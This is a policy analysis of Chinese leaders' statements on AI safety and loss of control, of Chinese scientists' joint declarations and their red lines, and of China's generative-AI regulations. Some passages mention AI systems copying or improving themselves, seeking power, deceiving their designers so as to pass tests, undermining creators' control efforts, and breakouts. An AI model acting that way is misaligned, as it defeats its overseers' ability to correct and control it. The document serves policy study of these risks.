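The two texts that gave Chinese officials instructions don't specify which danger they address. The phrases about human control and loss of control come from statements aimed at least partly at foreigners, so a hawk might reasonably suspect that Beijing uses them only for foreign audiences. One way to check is to look at where the phrases originated and what Xi has told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior officials.

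### Where "human control" came from

For years Chinese leaders called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) thought the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control of the technology more than the technical safety of AI systems.

Chinese experts called for human control over AI before Xi did. In September 2021, the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance, which Xue Lan chaired, published a set of ethical norms. One of them was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Nearly the same words appeared two years later in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he presented to other countries.

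Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Days later, China's ambassador asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists human control among the duties of developers, along with making their systems easier to explain and predict. It does not forbid any capability, and although it calls for tests based on levels of risk, it does not specify what should happen to a system that fails them.

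The Initiative also says that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and it opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which is effectively an objection to the American chip controls. Equal rights would be compatible with a limit that applied equally to both countries, but not with one that kept China permanently behind.

### An instruction without a named danger

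The Third Plenum is a meeting of Party leaders, held about once every five years, that sets economic and social policy. In July 2024 it called for China to set up oversight of AI anquan, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". The Party's official English translation uses "safety", while Bloomberg (2024) wrote of an "AI security supervision system".

Sheehan also thinks the clause is about public safety, not online content. The clause follows mentions of food, drugs and biosecurity, and comes directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity. The China Media Project (2024) wrote that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda".

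The Party then explained the clause in two different ways. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A later opinion article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Officials could have come away with different priorities depending on which one they read.

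### Brakes and rhinos

At Davos, Ding Xuexiang described a brake on AI as something that lets it go faster, though his remarks are easy to mistake for a call to slow down. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, reports that he compared AI to driving on an expressway, where nobody feels safe pressing the gas pedal without knowing that the brake works.

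Ding's other image is more useful to advocates of coordination. He said that if countries competed in a "disorderly" way, the result would be a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people fail to act on. No other statement in the table is so direct about the danger of competition between countries. Ding wanted "strong and effective rules" made through the UN, and cited the UN's experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity. But he didn't say what the rules would forbid, and he was confident that China's existing regulation could manage AI.

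Xi spoke to the Party's leaders about AI safety twice in the following months. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, reports that he raised it on February 28, 2025, at a Politburo session on "constructing a safer China". A second session, in April, was entirely about AI, which had happened only once before, in 2018. According to a published summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), Xi told officials to speed up work on laws and ethical standards and to build a system for "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response".

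Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session disagreed about how new this was. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". The summary also gave safety a whole paragraph rather than the usual sentence or two. Scott Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier Party statements. The summary did not mention language models, AGI or superintelligence, and the professor who briefed the leaders, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition.

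Both sides have a point. "Unprecedented" is a strong word, but it could describe mass unemployment as well as a system that escapes its operators. The emergency response system is a better clue to what Xi meant, since governments build such systems more often for sudden events such as cyberattacks and accidents than for bias or lost jobs. But China's revised national emergency plan had mentioned similar arrangements that February, so Xi may have been endorsing work that officials had already started.

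The same summary shows that "controllable" can mean different things. In the paragraph on safety, Xi wanted AI to be controllable (可控). Earlier, he wanted chips and software to be 自主可控, "autonomous" and "controllable", which DigiChina's editor takes to mean free of problematic dependence on foreigners. An official could fully obey the earlier instruction by buying Chinese chips. Xi also wanted China to "take the lead and gain an advantage" in AI, and told the leadership to face up to China's gaps and "redouble our efforts".

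By comparison, Li Qiang said very little about severe risk in his Shanghai speech that July. Geopolitechs (2025) summarizes his three suggestions as wider access to AI, joint innovation and joint governance. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

In November 2025 the Politburo discussed control of the internet. CSET's translators concluded in *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) that Xi seemed to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of online discussion than as a threat to it. This weakens the case that the Party will restrain AI out of fear for its own rule. Xi could still fear a system that nobody controls, but he evidently expects China's current AI to be useful to the Party.

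### "Loss of control" in 2026

Technical bodies under the Chinese government were using the idea of loss of control (shikong, 失控) before Xi did. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports growing concern about it in a plan for technical standards published in 2025. Xi warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on his later Shanghai speech that the January session was about future technologies in general, so he was not speaking only about AI.

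That remark is the best evidence against the idea that the phrase is meant for foreign audiences. Xi made it to the Party's own leaders before the July attack on Hugging Face, so he wasn't reacting to the attack. The evidence is weaker because he didn't name AI.

Li Qiang used similar words in front of foreigners in June. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses" and said "there could be serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace. He had just been talking about AI, but his warning covered technology in general. "Losing control" could mean that operators lose control of machines or that governments lose control of an industry.

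Xi removed most of that ambiguity in his Shanghai speech in July. According to the official text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which Xi applied the phrase specifically to AI. Xi also asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks presumably come from the system itself, and secondary risks from its effects on society. Arcesati thinks the distinction might reflect concern about flaws in how models are designed.

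She still doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue its makers' aims. The Party's main theory journal had published an essay on human control the day before. She thinks the essay means something broader by control than Western debates about superintelligence do, including preserving human judgment and power. A society could lose that kind of control by letting AI systems make too many decisions, even if the systems did what their makers intended.

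Xi objected to American technology restrictions in the same part of his speech where he warned about AI risk. Immediately after asking for AI to remain under human control, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". This doesn't rule out a mutual limit, which would put neither country's security first. But Chinese negotiators could cite his words if Washington offers safety cooperation and keeps the chip controls.

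When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), which relied on Xinhua. The wording is almost the same as in 2023, so it is little new evidence of his beliefs. But he raised AI safety even though Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days earlier, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. If he cared about AI safety only as a way to get chips, this would have been a good time not to mention it.

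### Faster governance, at full speed

In these statements, the leaders propose no limit on what an AI system may be able to do or how quickly it may improve. The phrase "always under human control" comes closest to a red line, but nobody has defined a test for it.

When the leaders mention speed, they mostly want regulation to keep up with AI. Ding says that a working brake is needed before accelerating. Li worries that governance will fall behind. Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability" (既跑得快又跑得稳). None of the three has suggested limiting the pace of AI development. They may assume that regulators can always go faster. Xue Lan has warned that companies may not know when their next model will cross a line, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

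The development plans are also much more specific than the warnings. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan, for spreading AI through the economy, has these targets, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security website:

- by 2027, intelligent applications reach 70% penetration, with AI integrated into six major sectors;
- by 2030, penetration exceeds 90%;
- by 2035, China has fully entered an "intelligent economy".

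AI Plus also has a clause on safety. A commentary from the Digital China Summit (2025) says the plan requires "a new system for security governance", and lists both laws that balance innovation with risk and safe interaction between people, robots and "digital humans". It would be much harder to show that an official had failed to build this system than that he had missed the 70% target.

A cap on the largest training runs might leave the AI Plus targets within reach. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) uses cautious language about general AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from AI Safety in China, notes that the plan's phrase about "exploring pathways" implies no near-term date, and that the Chinese term (通用人工智能) doesn't necessarily mean what Americans mean by AGI. The plan calls for developing large general-purpose models and specialized industrial ones in parallel. It also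 has substantive content on AI safety, which the previous plan mentioned only briefly.

So Beijing might give up less by accepting a limit on frontier models than its talk of taking the lead suggests. But Sheehan reports that advisers often repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Someone who believes this will see a slowdown as dangerous in itself, and to accept a slowdown will want strong evidence of a greater danger.

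The Shanghai conference of July 2026 had the same priorities. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) begins its list of points with innovation, AI in every industry, open source and data. The concerns in its introduction are about ethics, data security and regulation. In his speech, Xi gave figures for the help he offered poorer countries, such as 5,000 training places and a weather warning system for 30 countries, but he gave none on safety.

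In July Xi also continued to encourage open source. Kendra Schaefer, the consultant who would not count on China to limit AI out of fear for Party rule, noted that open release becomes riskier as models grow more capable, though she did expect stricter testing of Chinese models before release. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, so a government that thought dangerous capabilities were close would have a strong reason to stop the most advanced releases. Xi's continued support for open source suggests that he did not yet think they were close.

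Global Times (2026) reported that, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Li had proposed the intergovernmental body, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi presented it as an answer to developing countries' demands. Schaefer sees it as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance, and wants to see more countries join before concluding that it is gaining ground. Beijing could use the organization to promote safety standards among its members, but if its purpose is to compete with Washington, the two governments are unlikely to agree on limits there.

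### Chan's explanation

Kyle Chan argues that China's slower progress makes a takeoff, or rapid self-improvement by AI, seem far away. That would explain why China's leaders warn about AI's risks while pushing ahead with it. Chan writes that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement, but that policymakers focus on supply chains and adoption.

In Chan's account, these policymakers fear more familiar harms, such as deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that contradict the Party line on Tiananmen Square, threats to children's safety, and users who become psychologically dependent on a chatbot. They most fear unrest, or a mass movement strong enough to bring down the Party. Chan finds no Chinese leader or company founder who talks as Sam Altman did in 2015, when he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

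The official texts mostly fit Chan's account. The Politburo's April 2025 summary did not mention AGI, and the five-year plan sets no date for general AI. But Chan infers policymakers' beliefs largely from their priorities, and a country short of chips might concentrate on adoption whatever it believed about takeoff. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session, thought Chinese policymakers tacitly favored AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Leaders with that attitude might keep pursuing AGI even if they thought takeoff was near.

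Chan's argument could also soon be out of date, because he attributes Chinese calm about AI risk to Chinese models being behind the frontier. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in July that Beijing had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but had become more proactive as they approached the frontier.

Chan names two exceptions, cybersecurity and runaway AI. On cybersecurity, Chinese officials quickly warned users about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that could leak their data. OpenClaw was followed by Anthropic's Mythos, a model with much stronger cyberattack abilities, and by an experimental American tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. On runaway AI, Chinese state media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face, and the Cyberspace Administration official who warned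 of "extreme loss of control" was referring to American breakouts.

Almost everything in both exceptions happened in America or involved American technology. A Chinese official could take all of it seriously and conclude that Beijing needs better defenses and prompt warning from Washington when an American system escapes. That conclusion would support incident notification much more than a limit on Chinese labs. Chan also recommends a modest start, with the two governments acknowledging how each sees the risks before they argue about a global slowdown or a treaty.

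### Whether attention has grown

Chinese leaders' own words suggest that they are paying more attention to AI safety. Xi's 2023 Initiative mentioned human control in one clause about developers' duties. By April 2025, safety had its own paragraph in a Politburo summary, and in 2026, within a month of each other, Xi and Li both warned of losing control of AI. Lu writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or give it "a dutiful nod", but that Xi gave it more substantial attention at a national science conference a few days before his Shanghai speech.

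Some of this growth may have little to do with concern about the risks. Leaders talk about every aspect of AI more than they did in 2023, so they would mention its dangers more often even if their views hadn't changed. Lu also suggests that a country that sells AI to the world and wants to lead on its governance has to show that it understands other countries' worries. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

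That motive explains the speeches in Dalian and Shanghai well. It explains the January Politburo session less well, and it cannot explain why a ministry committee wrote about human control in 2021, when few foreigners were listening. Most likely, Chinese experts and technical bodies took up these ideas out of real concern, and the leaders adopted them later, when the ideas had also become useful abroad. The leaders therefore probably give severe risk more attention than they did in 2023, but in their speeches they have said almost nothing about whether they would give anything up because of it.

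### What would count as a change

Another speech asking for AI to stay under human control would add almost nothing. These statements would be more informative, roughly in ascending order:

1. A Politburo summary that names systems able to improve themselves. It would show that the leadership had considered the danger that most worries coordination advocates, and it would weaken Chan's account.
2. A public offer by Xi to forbid a specific capability in China if Washington forbids it too. Beijing could still be bluffing, but an American acceptance would expose the bluff.
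3. A directive that lets a named body stop a training run or a release because of what the model can do. Companies would lose money if the body used that power.
4. A revision of AI Plus that makes its targets wait for safety tests. Officials would then have permission to miss a development goal, and the leadership would have put safety first at a visible price.

The third would matter even without an American deal, because Beijing could hardly keep a promise about dangerous capabilities if nobody in China had the authority to stop a lab. In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching for something similar: a new or stronger institution for frontier safety, like the British and American AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in early 2025, partly fits that description. It is a network of research institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to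 those institutes. It claimed government backing, but AI Safety in China found no public endorsement from government representatives at the time, and could not tell what authority the association had within China or how well it could test models.

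## What Chinese scientists have signed

China's leaders have proposed no limit on what an AI system may do, but some of the country's best-known scientists have. Since 2023 they have joined foreign colleagues in calling for red lines, delays before companies release dangerous models, and a ban on superintelligence. Coordination advocates often cite these appeals because they come much closer to mutual limits than anything in Xi's speeches. But a scientist's signature doesn't commit Beijing, so it matters who the signers are and whether the Party's leaders listen to them.

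### Eight documents

Four people sign these statements most often. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, is dean of two schools at Tsinghua University. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College.

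The shortest document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is one sentence long. Five others come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track 2 meetings. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists early signatories. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was released during a session of the UN General Assembly, a month before the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

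| Date | Document | What the signatories asked for | Signatories at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 30, 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Zhang Ya-Qin; Zeng; Zhan Xianyuan, assistant professor at Tsinghua |
| October 2023 | Dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Zeng; Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) |
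| March 10–11, 2024 | Dialogue in Beijing | Five red lines | The Ditchley four; Xue; Fu Ying, former vice foreign minister; Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, chairman and director of BAAI; Yang Yaodong, Peking University; Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; Tian Suning, investor |
| September 5–8, 2024 | Dialogue in Venice | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | Yao; Xue; Zeng; Fu Ying; Zhang Hongjiang; Wang; Yang Yaodong; Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu; He Tianxing, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
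| July 22–25, 2025 | Dialogue in Shanghai | Mandatory safety tests, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Xue; Fu Ying; Tian Tian; He; Lu; Wei Kai and Hu Naying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT); Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun; Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong, Fudan University; Xu Wei, Tsinghua; Fu Jie, Shanghai AI Laboratory; Brian Tse, Concordia AI |
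| September 22, 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | An enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Zeng; Xue; Huang; Tang; Zhan; Tse; Liang Zheng, vice dean at Tsinghua's AI governance institute |
| October 22, 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |
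| April 17–19, 2026 | Dialogue in London | Joint efforts by states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |

The extinction statement, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) prints in full, calls for no specific action. More than 370 people had signed it when it came out, and TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among them.

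The Global Call for AI Red Lines sets a deadline but leaves the red lines themselves to later negotiations, offering only examples. One example is a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring, which a Chinese professor could hardly have endorsed in public, so leaving the lines undefined probably helped the organizers collect signatures in China. The deadline is now weeks away, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to talks and an incident channel. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, joined the call as an organization, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though the call's *Individual Signatories* page lists staff from all three.

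The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also names Peng Zhang, a company executive who is presumably the head of Zhipu. Zhipu's chief executive certainly signed the earlier Beijing text, which warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Kyle Chan found no Chinese company founder who talks about AI as Sam Altman did in 2015, but signing that warning comes fairly close.

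Participants in the first two dialogues called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funds on safety and governance. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue made the same request in a paper with Western scientists, which appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Science* in 2024. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report found that Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang also supported a minimum individually, but that Chinese experts who named a figure put it between 10% and 20%. Signatories of a joint text may therefore favor less spending than it calls for.

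### The five Beijing red lines

Silicon UK quotes the first red line as saying that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of systems that cross any of the five lines. Whether a foreign government could check compliance differs from line to line:

| Red line | What an AI system must not do | Could a foreign government check? |
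|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Copying, yes, by testing the model. Improvement, hardly, because it happens inside the lab |
| Power seeking | Unduly increase its own power and influence | Not until someone defines "unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction | Yes, if experts can test the model, though they would have to keep the results secret |
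| Cyberattacks | Carry out seriously harmful attacks on its own | Yes, by testing the model on a simulated network |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other dangers | Poorly, because a model that was good at this would pass the test |

Every "yes" in the table requires access to the model. Chinese labs release many models with open weights, so an American agency can download and test them without asking Beijing, while the most advanced American models are closed. That makes Chinese compliance somewhat easier to check than American compliance, but only after a model is released. To check an unreleased model, inspectors would need access to the lab.

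The first Beijing red line also has a large gap. AI systems could do nearly all the work of designing their successors without crossing it, as long as engineers approved every training run and helped a little. Amodei's proposed waiting period between models would slow that kind of development, but the red line might not.

In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes that developers show their own governments that a system won't cross the red lines. An international body could later verify that governments enforce this, and countries could deny market access to those that don't comply. Eleven people at Chinese institutions signed the statement. Beijing objects to "unilateral coercive measures" in AI, but denying market access is compatible with that objection if both sides agree to the penalties in advance.

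No government adopted the red lines, and AI systems have since moved closer to them. In Shanghai, sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". In London they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. By then they had dropped their call for a ban on systems capable of cyberattacks. Instead, they wanted governments and developers to set thresholds above which a model needs testing and perhaps a delayed release, and companies to check users' identities. This is a sensible way to handle systems that already exist, but governments that had signed a red line could be just as tempted to relax it.

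The London text mainly warns that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals will gain abilities that only states used to have. It mentions loss of control only as a later danger. Beijing and Washington can agree more easily on the threat of misuse, because neither has to admit that its own companies' systems might be uncontrollable. That threat gives them a much stronger reason to restrict who can use a powerful model than to slow its development.

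### How a dialogue produces a statement

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell founded the dialogues in 2023, and the Safe AI Forum runs them. At the time of the Beijing meeting, the forum was a project of the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Each meeting has had local or academic partners. The state-backed BAAI helped host the Beijing meeting, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, was a partner in Shanghai. IDAIS names these hosts but does not say who pays for the meetings.

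The meetings last two to four days. Participants discuss the risks, agree on a text and then present it to people with more power. They met senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, in Venice. The organizers' staff often sign too.

A consensus reached this way includes only people who accepted an invitation and were willing to sign the result. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue but did not sign, although two of his researchers did. He may have disagreed with the text, or, as the head of a state-backed laboratory, he may have had to be more careful than his staff.

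Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the London statement in both English and Chinese and calls the English version the original. The Chinese translation keeps the demands but changes some of the numbers, apparently through carelessness. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese.

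IDAIS reports that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but this is the organizers' account of a polite meeting, and expressing enthusiasm commits the officials to nothing. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took the officials' attendance as a hint of tacit government support. "Toleration" seems a safer word, because the meeting could hardly have gone ahead at a state-backed institute's invitation if the government had objected, but allowing scientists to propose a rule does not show that the government would accept it.

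Few other unofficial meetings deal with the same dangers. Concordia AI counted eight Chinese–Western dialogues on AI between 2022 and May 2024, only two of which focused on frontier safety. US–China dialogues on all subjects numbered more than 40. Most participants in the AI dialogues were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists or people from companies. Chinese experts have also joined broader scientific projects. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose priorities include measuring the risk of losing control, lists CAICT's Hu Naying.

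### What Pugwash achieved

Supporters of the dialogues compare them to the Pugwash conferences, which began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, helped host the Venice dialogue, so the magazine has a reason to make the comparison flattering.

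It is hard to tell how much scientists contributed to any of these treaties. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and fear of another crisis might have been reason enough. Scientists can still usefully work out, before leaders want a deal, what it would forbid and how each side would check that the other was complying. The Venice proposals on verification are an example.

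Noema's list also includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. So even on a generous view of Pugwash, scientists helped governments write agreements but couldn't make them comply.

### From the signatories to the leadership

Xue Lan has the best-documented access to policymaking, through the State Council and the ministry committee that called for human control of AI before Xi did. Xi's Initiative uses similar wording, which suggests but doesn't prove that the committee influenced it.

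The term "red lines" shows why similar wording can mislead. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 about red lines that AI must not cross. The scientists met in Beijing two months later. They may have been following the premier, or he may have picked up the idea from earlier expert discussions.

Zeng Yi's documented roles are mostly international. He served on the UN's advisory body on AI and told the Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. He and Xue also spoke on Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026, where, according to MIRI, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Yao, Zeng and Xue all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as partly a body for advising the government. Zhang Ya-Qin's standing comes from his positions at Baidu and Tsinghua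 and his foreign membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. These may well get him a hearing, but that is an inference.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying are less famous than these four but may be closer to the people who write rules. Their employer, CAICT, is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and some of its former leaders have become government officials. Wei also chairs a working group in an industry alliance that four central government departments oversee. Their signatures are the closest to official ones on the Shanghai statement, although a ministry can disown a researcher's signature much more easily than a minister's.

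Two scientists are known to have lectured Xi and China's other top leaders on AI, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025. Neither is on the lists from the first four dialogues. But in late 2023 Gao wrote in Party newspapers that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity", and he called for AI that people can control. He still opposes a general slowdown, and he is the adviser who said in Hong Kong that development is paramount.

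### How typical the signatories are

Twenty-five people at Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four dialogue statements, for a total of 43 signatures. Yao signed all four, and five others signed three each. Counting signatures would therefore overstate the number of Chinese scientists who hold these views.

Most of the 25 signatories are professors or work at state-backed institutes. The AI companies that employ signatories are Zhipu, ByteDance, StepFun and RealAI. ByteDance's Li Hang signed in a personal capacity. RealAI sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about AI. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Tencent signed.

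The lists also include nobody from the Cyberspace Administration, the state security ministry or the economic planning commission, the Chinese bodies that would have to approve a limit. Serving officials rarely sign scientists' statements, but they can, and an official from Singapore's digital development authority signed in Venice.

Polls don't show whether the public agrees with the signatories. In a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, 63% of respondents thought continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds were under 35, and it is unclear what the poll meant by loss of control. The poll also didn't measure how people weighed the danger against the benefits. Concordia AI, which reported the poll, knew of none at the time with a fully representative sample. It cautiously concluded that the Chinese public thinks AI could cause extinction,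 but believes the risks are controllable and expects the benefits to outweigh them.

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, seems to have a similar mixture of views. He and Zeng signed the 2023 letter asking labs to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, which is the closest any of these scientists has come to endorsing a limit on pace. Two years later, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear, though he didn't withdraw his support for the pause. He has also called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, but his own institute has produced little safety research.

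### Whether signing is costly

Chinese scientists seem to suffer little for signing. Zeng signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023 and has since become dean of a safety institute in Beijing. Tsinghua University advertises the London meeting on its English website, in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The texts mostly fit what Xi already says about human control and international cooperation, and they don't criticize the Party.

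Some signatories may mainly want to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists. This is more likely for people who took up the subject recently and say little of substance about it. It doesn't explain Huang well, because he was writing about a machine "superbrain" in 2015, when it brought him little obvious prestige. Scientists who aren't on the dialogues' lists have given similar warnings in China. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of the country's AI research, said at a Chinese internet conference in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines that were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist at RealAI, so he had a commercial reason to say this.

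Even if the scientists are sincere, their signatures give Beijing a respected voice in the foreign debate without committing it to anything. The signatures are good evidence that some Chinese scientists fear AI. But a government with no intention of accepting limits would probably allow them too, so they are weak evidence of what the leadership would accept.

One London demand could test how far the scientists can depart from Beijing's position. The signatories said that delaying the release of models with dangerous cyber abilities was particularly important for open-weight models. Such delays would hurt Chinese companies more than American companies that keep their best models closed. Tsinghua published the demand in Chinese that May, but Xi was still encouraging open source in July. If Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin kept pressing for the delays in front of Chinese officials, they would be opposing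 a policy Xi had just endorsed, which would make it much harder to dismiss them as saying what Beijing finds convenient.

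## What China's domestic rules restrain

Scientists can only ask for limits on AI, but Chinese regulators can impose them. Since 2023 they have required companies to assess public chatbots and file them with the Cyberspace Administration. If Beijing agreed to a limit with Washington, it would probably enforce it at home through a system like this one. How much the system proves about China's willingness depends on three separate questions:

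- Capacity: can the state stop a company from releasing a model?
- Will: has it ever delayed or blocked a model because the model might cause a catastrophe?
- Object: what do the rules apply to, and do they reach training or a company's internal use of its own models?

### Which systems the rules cover

China's main regulation for companies offering chatbots is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other departments. Under Article 2, the measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

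The company could therefore have trained the model and used it for a year to write its own software before the Interim Measures applied. In a July 2023 note, the law firm Han Kun noted that the April draft had no such explicit exemption. The drafters added one after public comments, and Han Kun thought the exemption greatly reduced the burden on companies during development.

This exemption is the most important part of the Interim Measures for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, because an AI system that designs its successor works inside the lab and doesn't need public users.

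The duty to file is narrower still. Under Article 17, a service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Because the test is whether the service can influence the public, a general chatbot easily qualifies, but a specialized protein-design tool might not, even if it could help someone make a weapon.

Officials have some discretion. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, an internet service also needs an assessment if its number of users rises sharply, if unlawful information has spread on it, or if cyberspace or police authorities at city level or above demand one in writing. Officials worried about a public model for some other reason could presumably use that last power.

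### What the company has to test

The details of the assessment are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Its 31 risks fall into five groups, and the company must write test questions for every risk:

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk |
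|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company can choose how to distribute the rest. It then has to pass three sets of checks:

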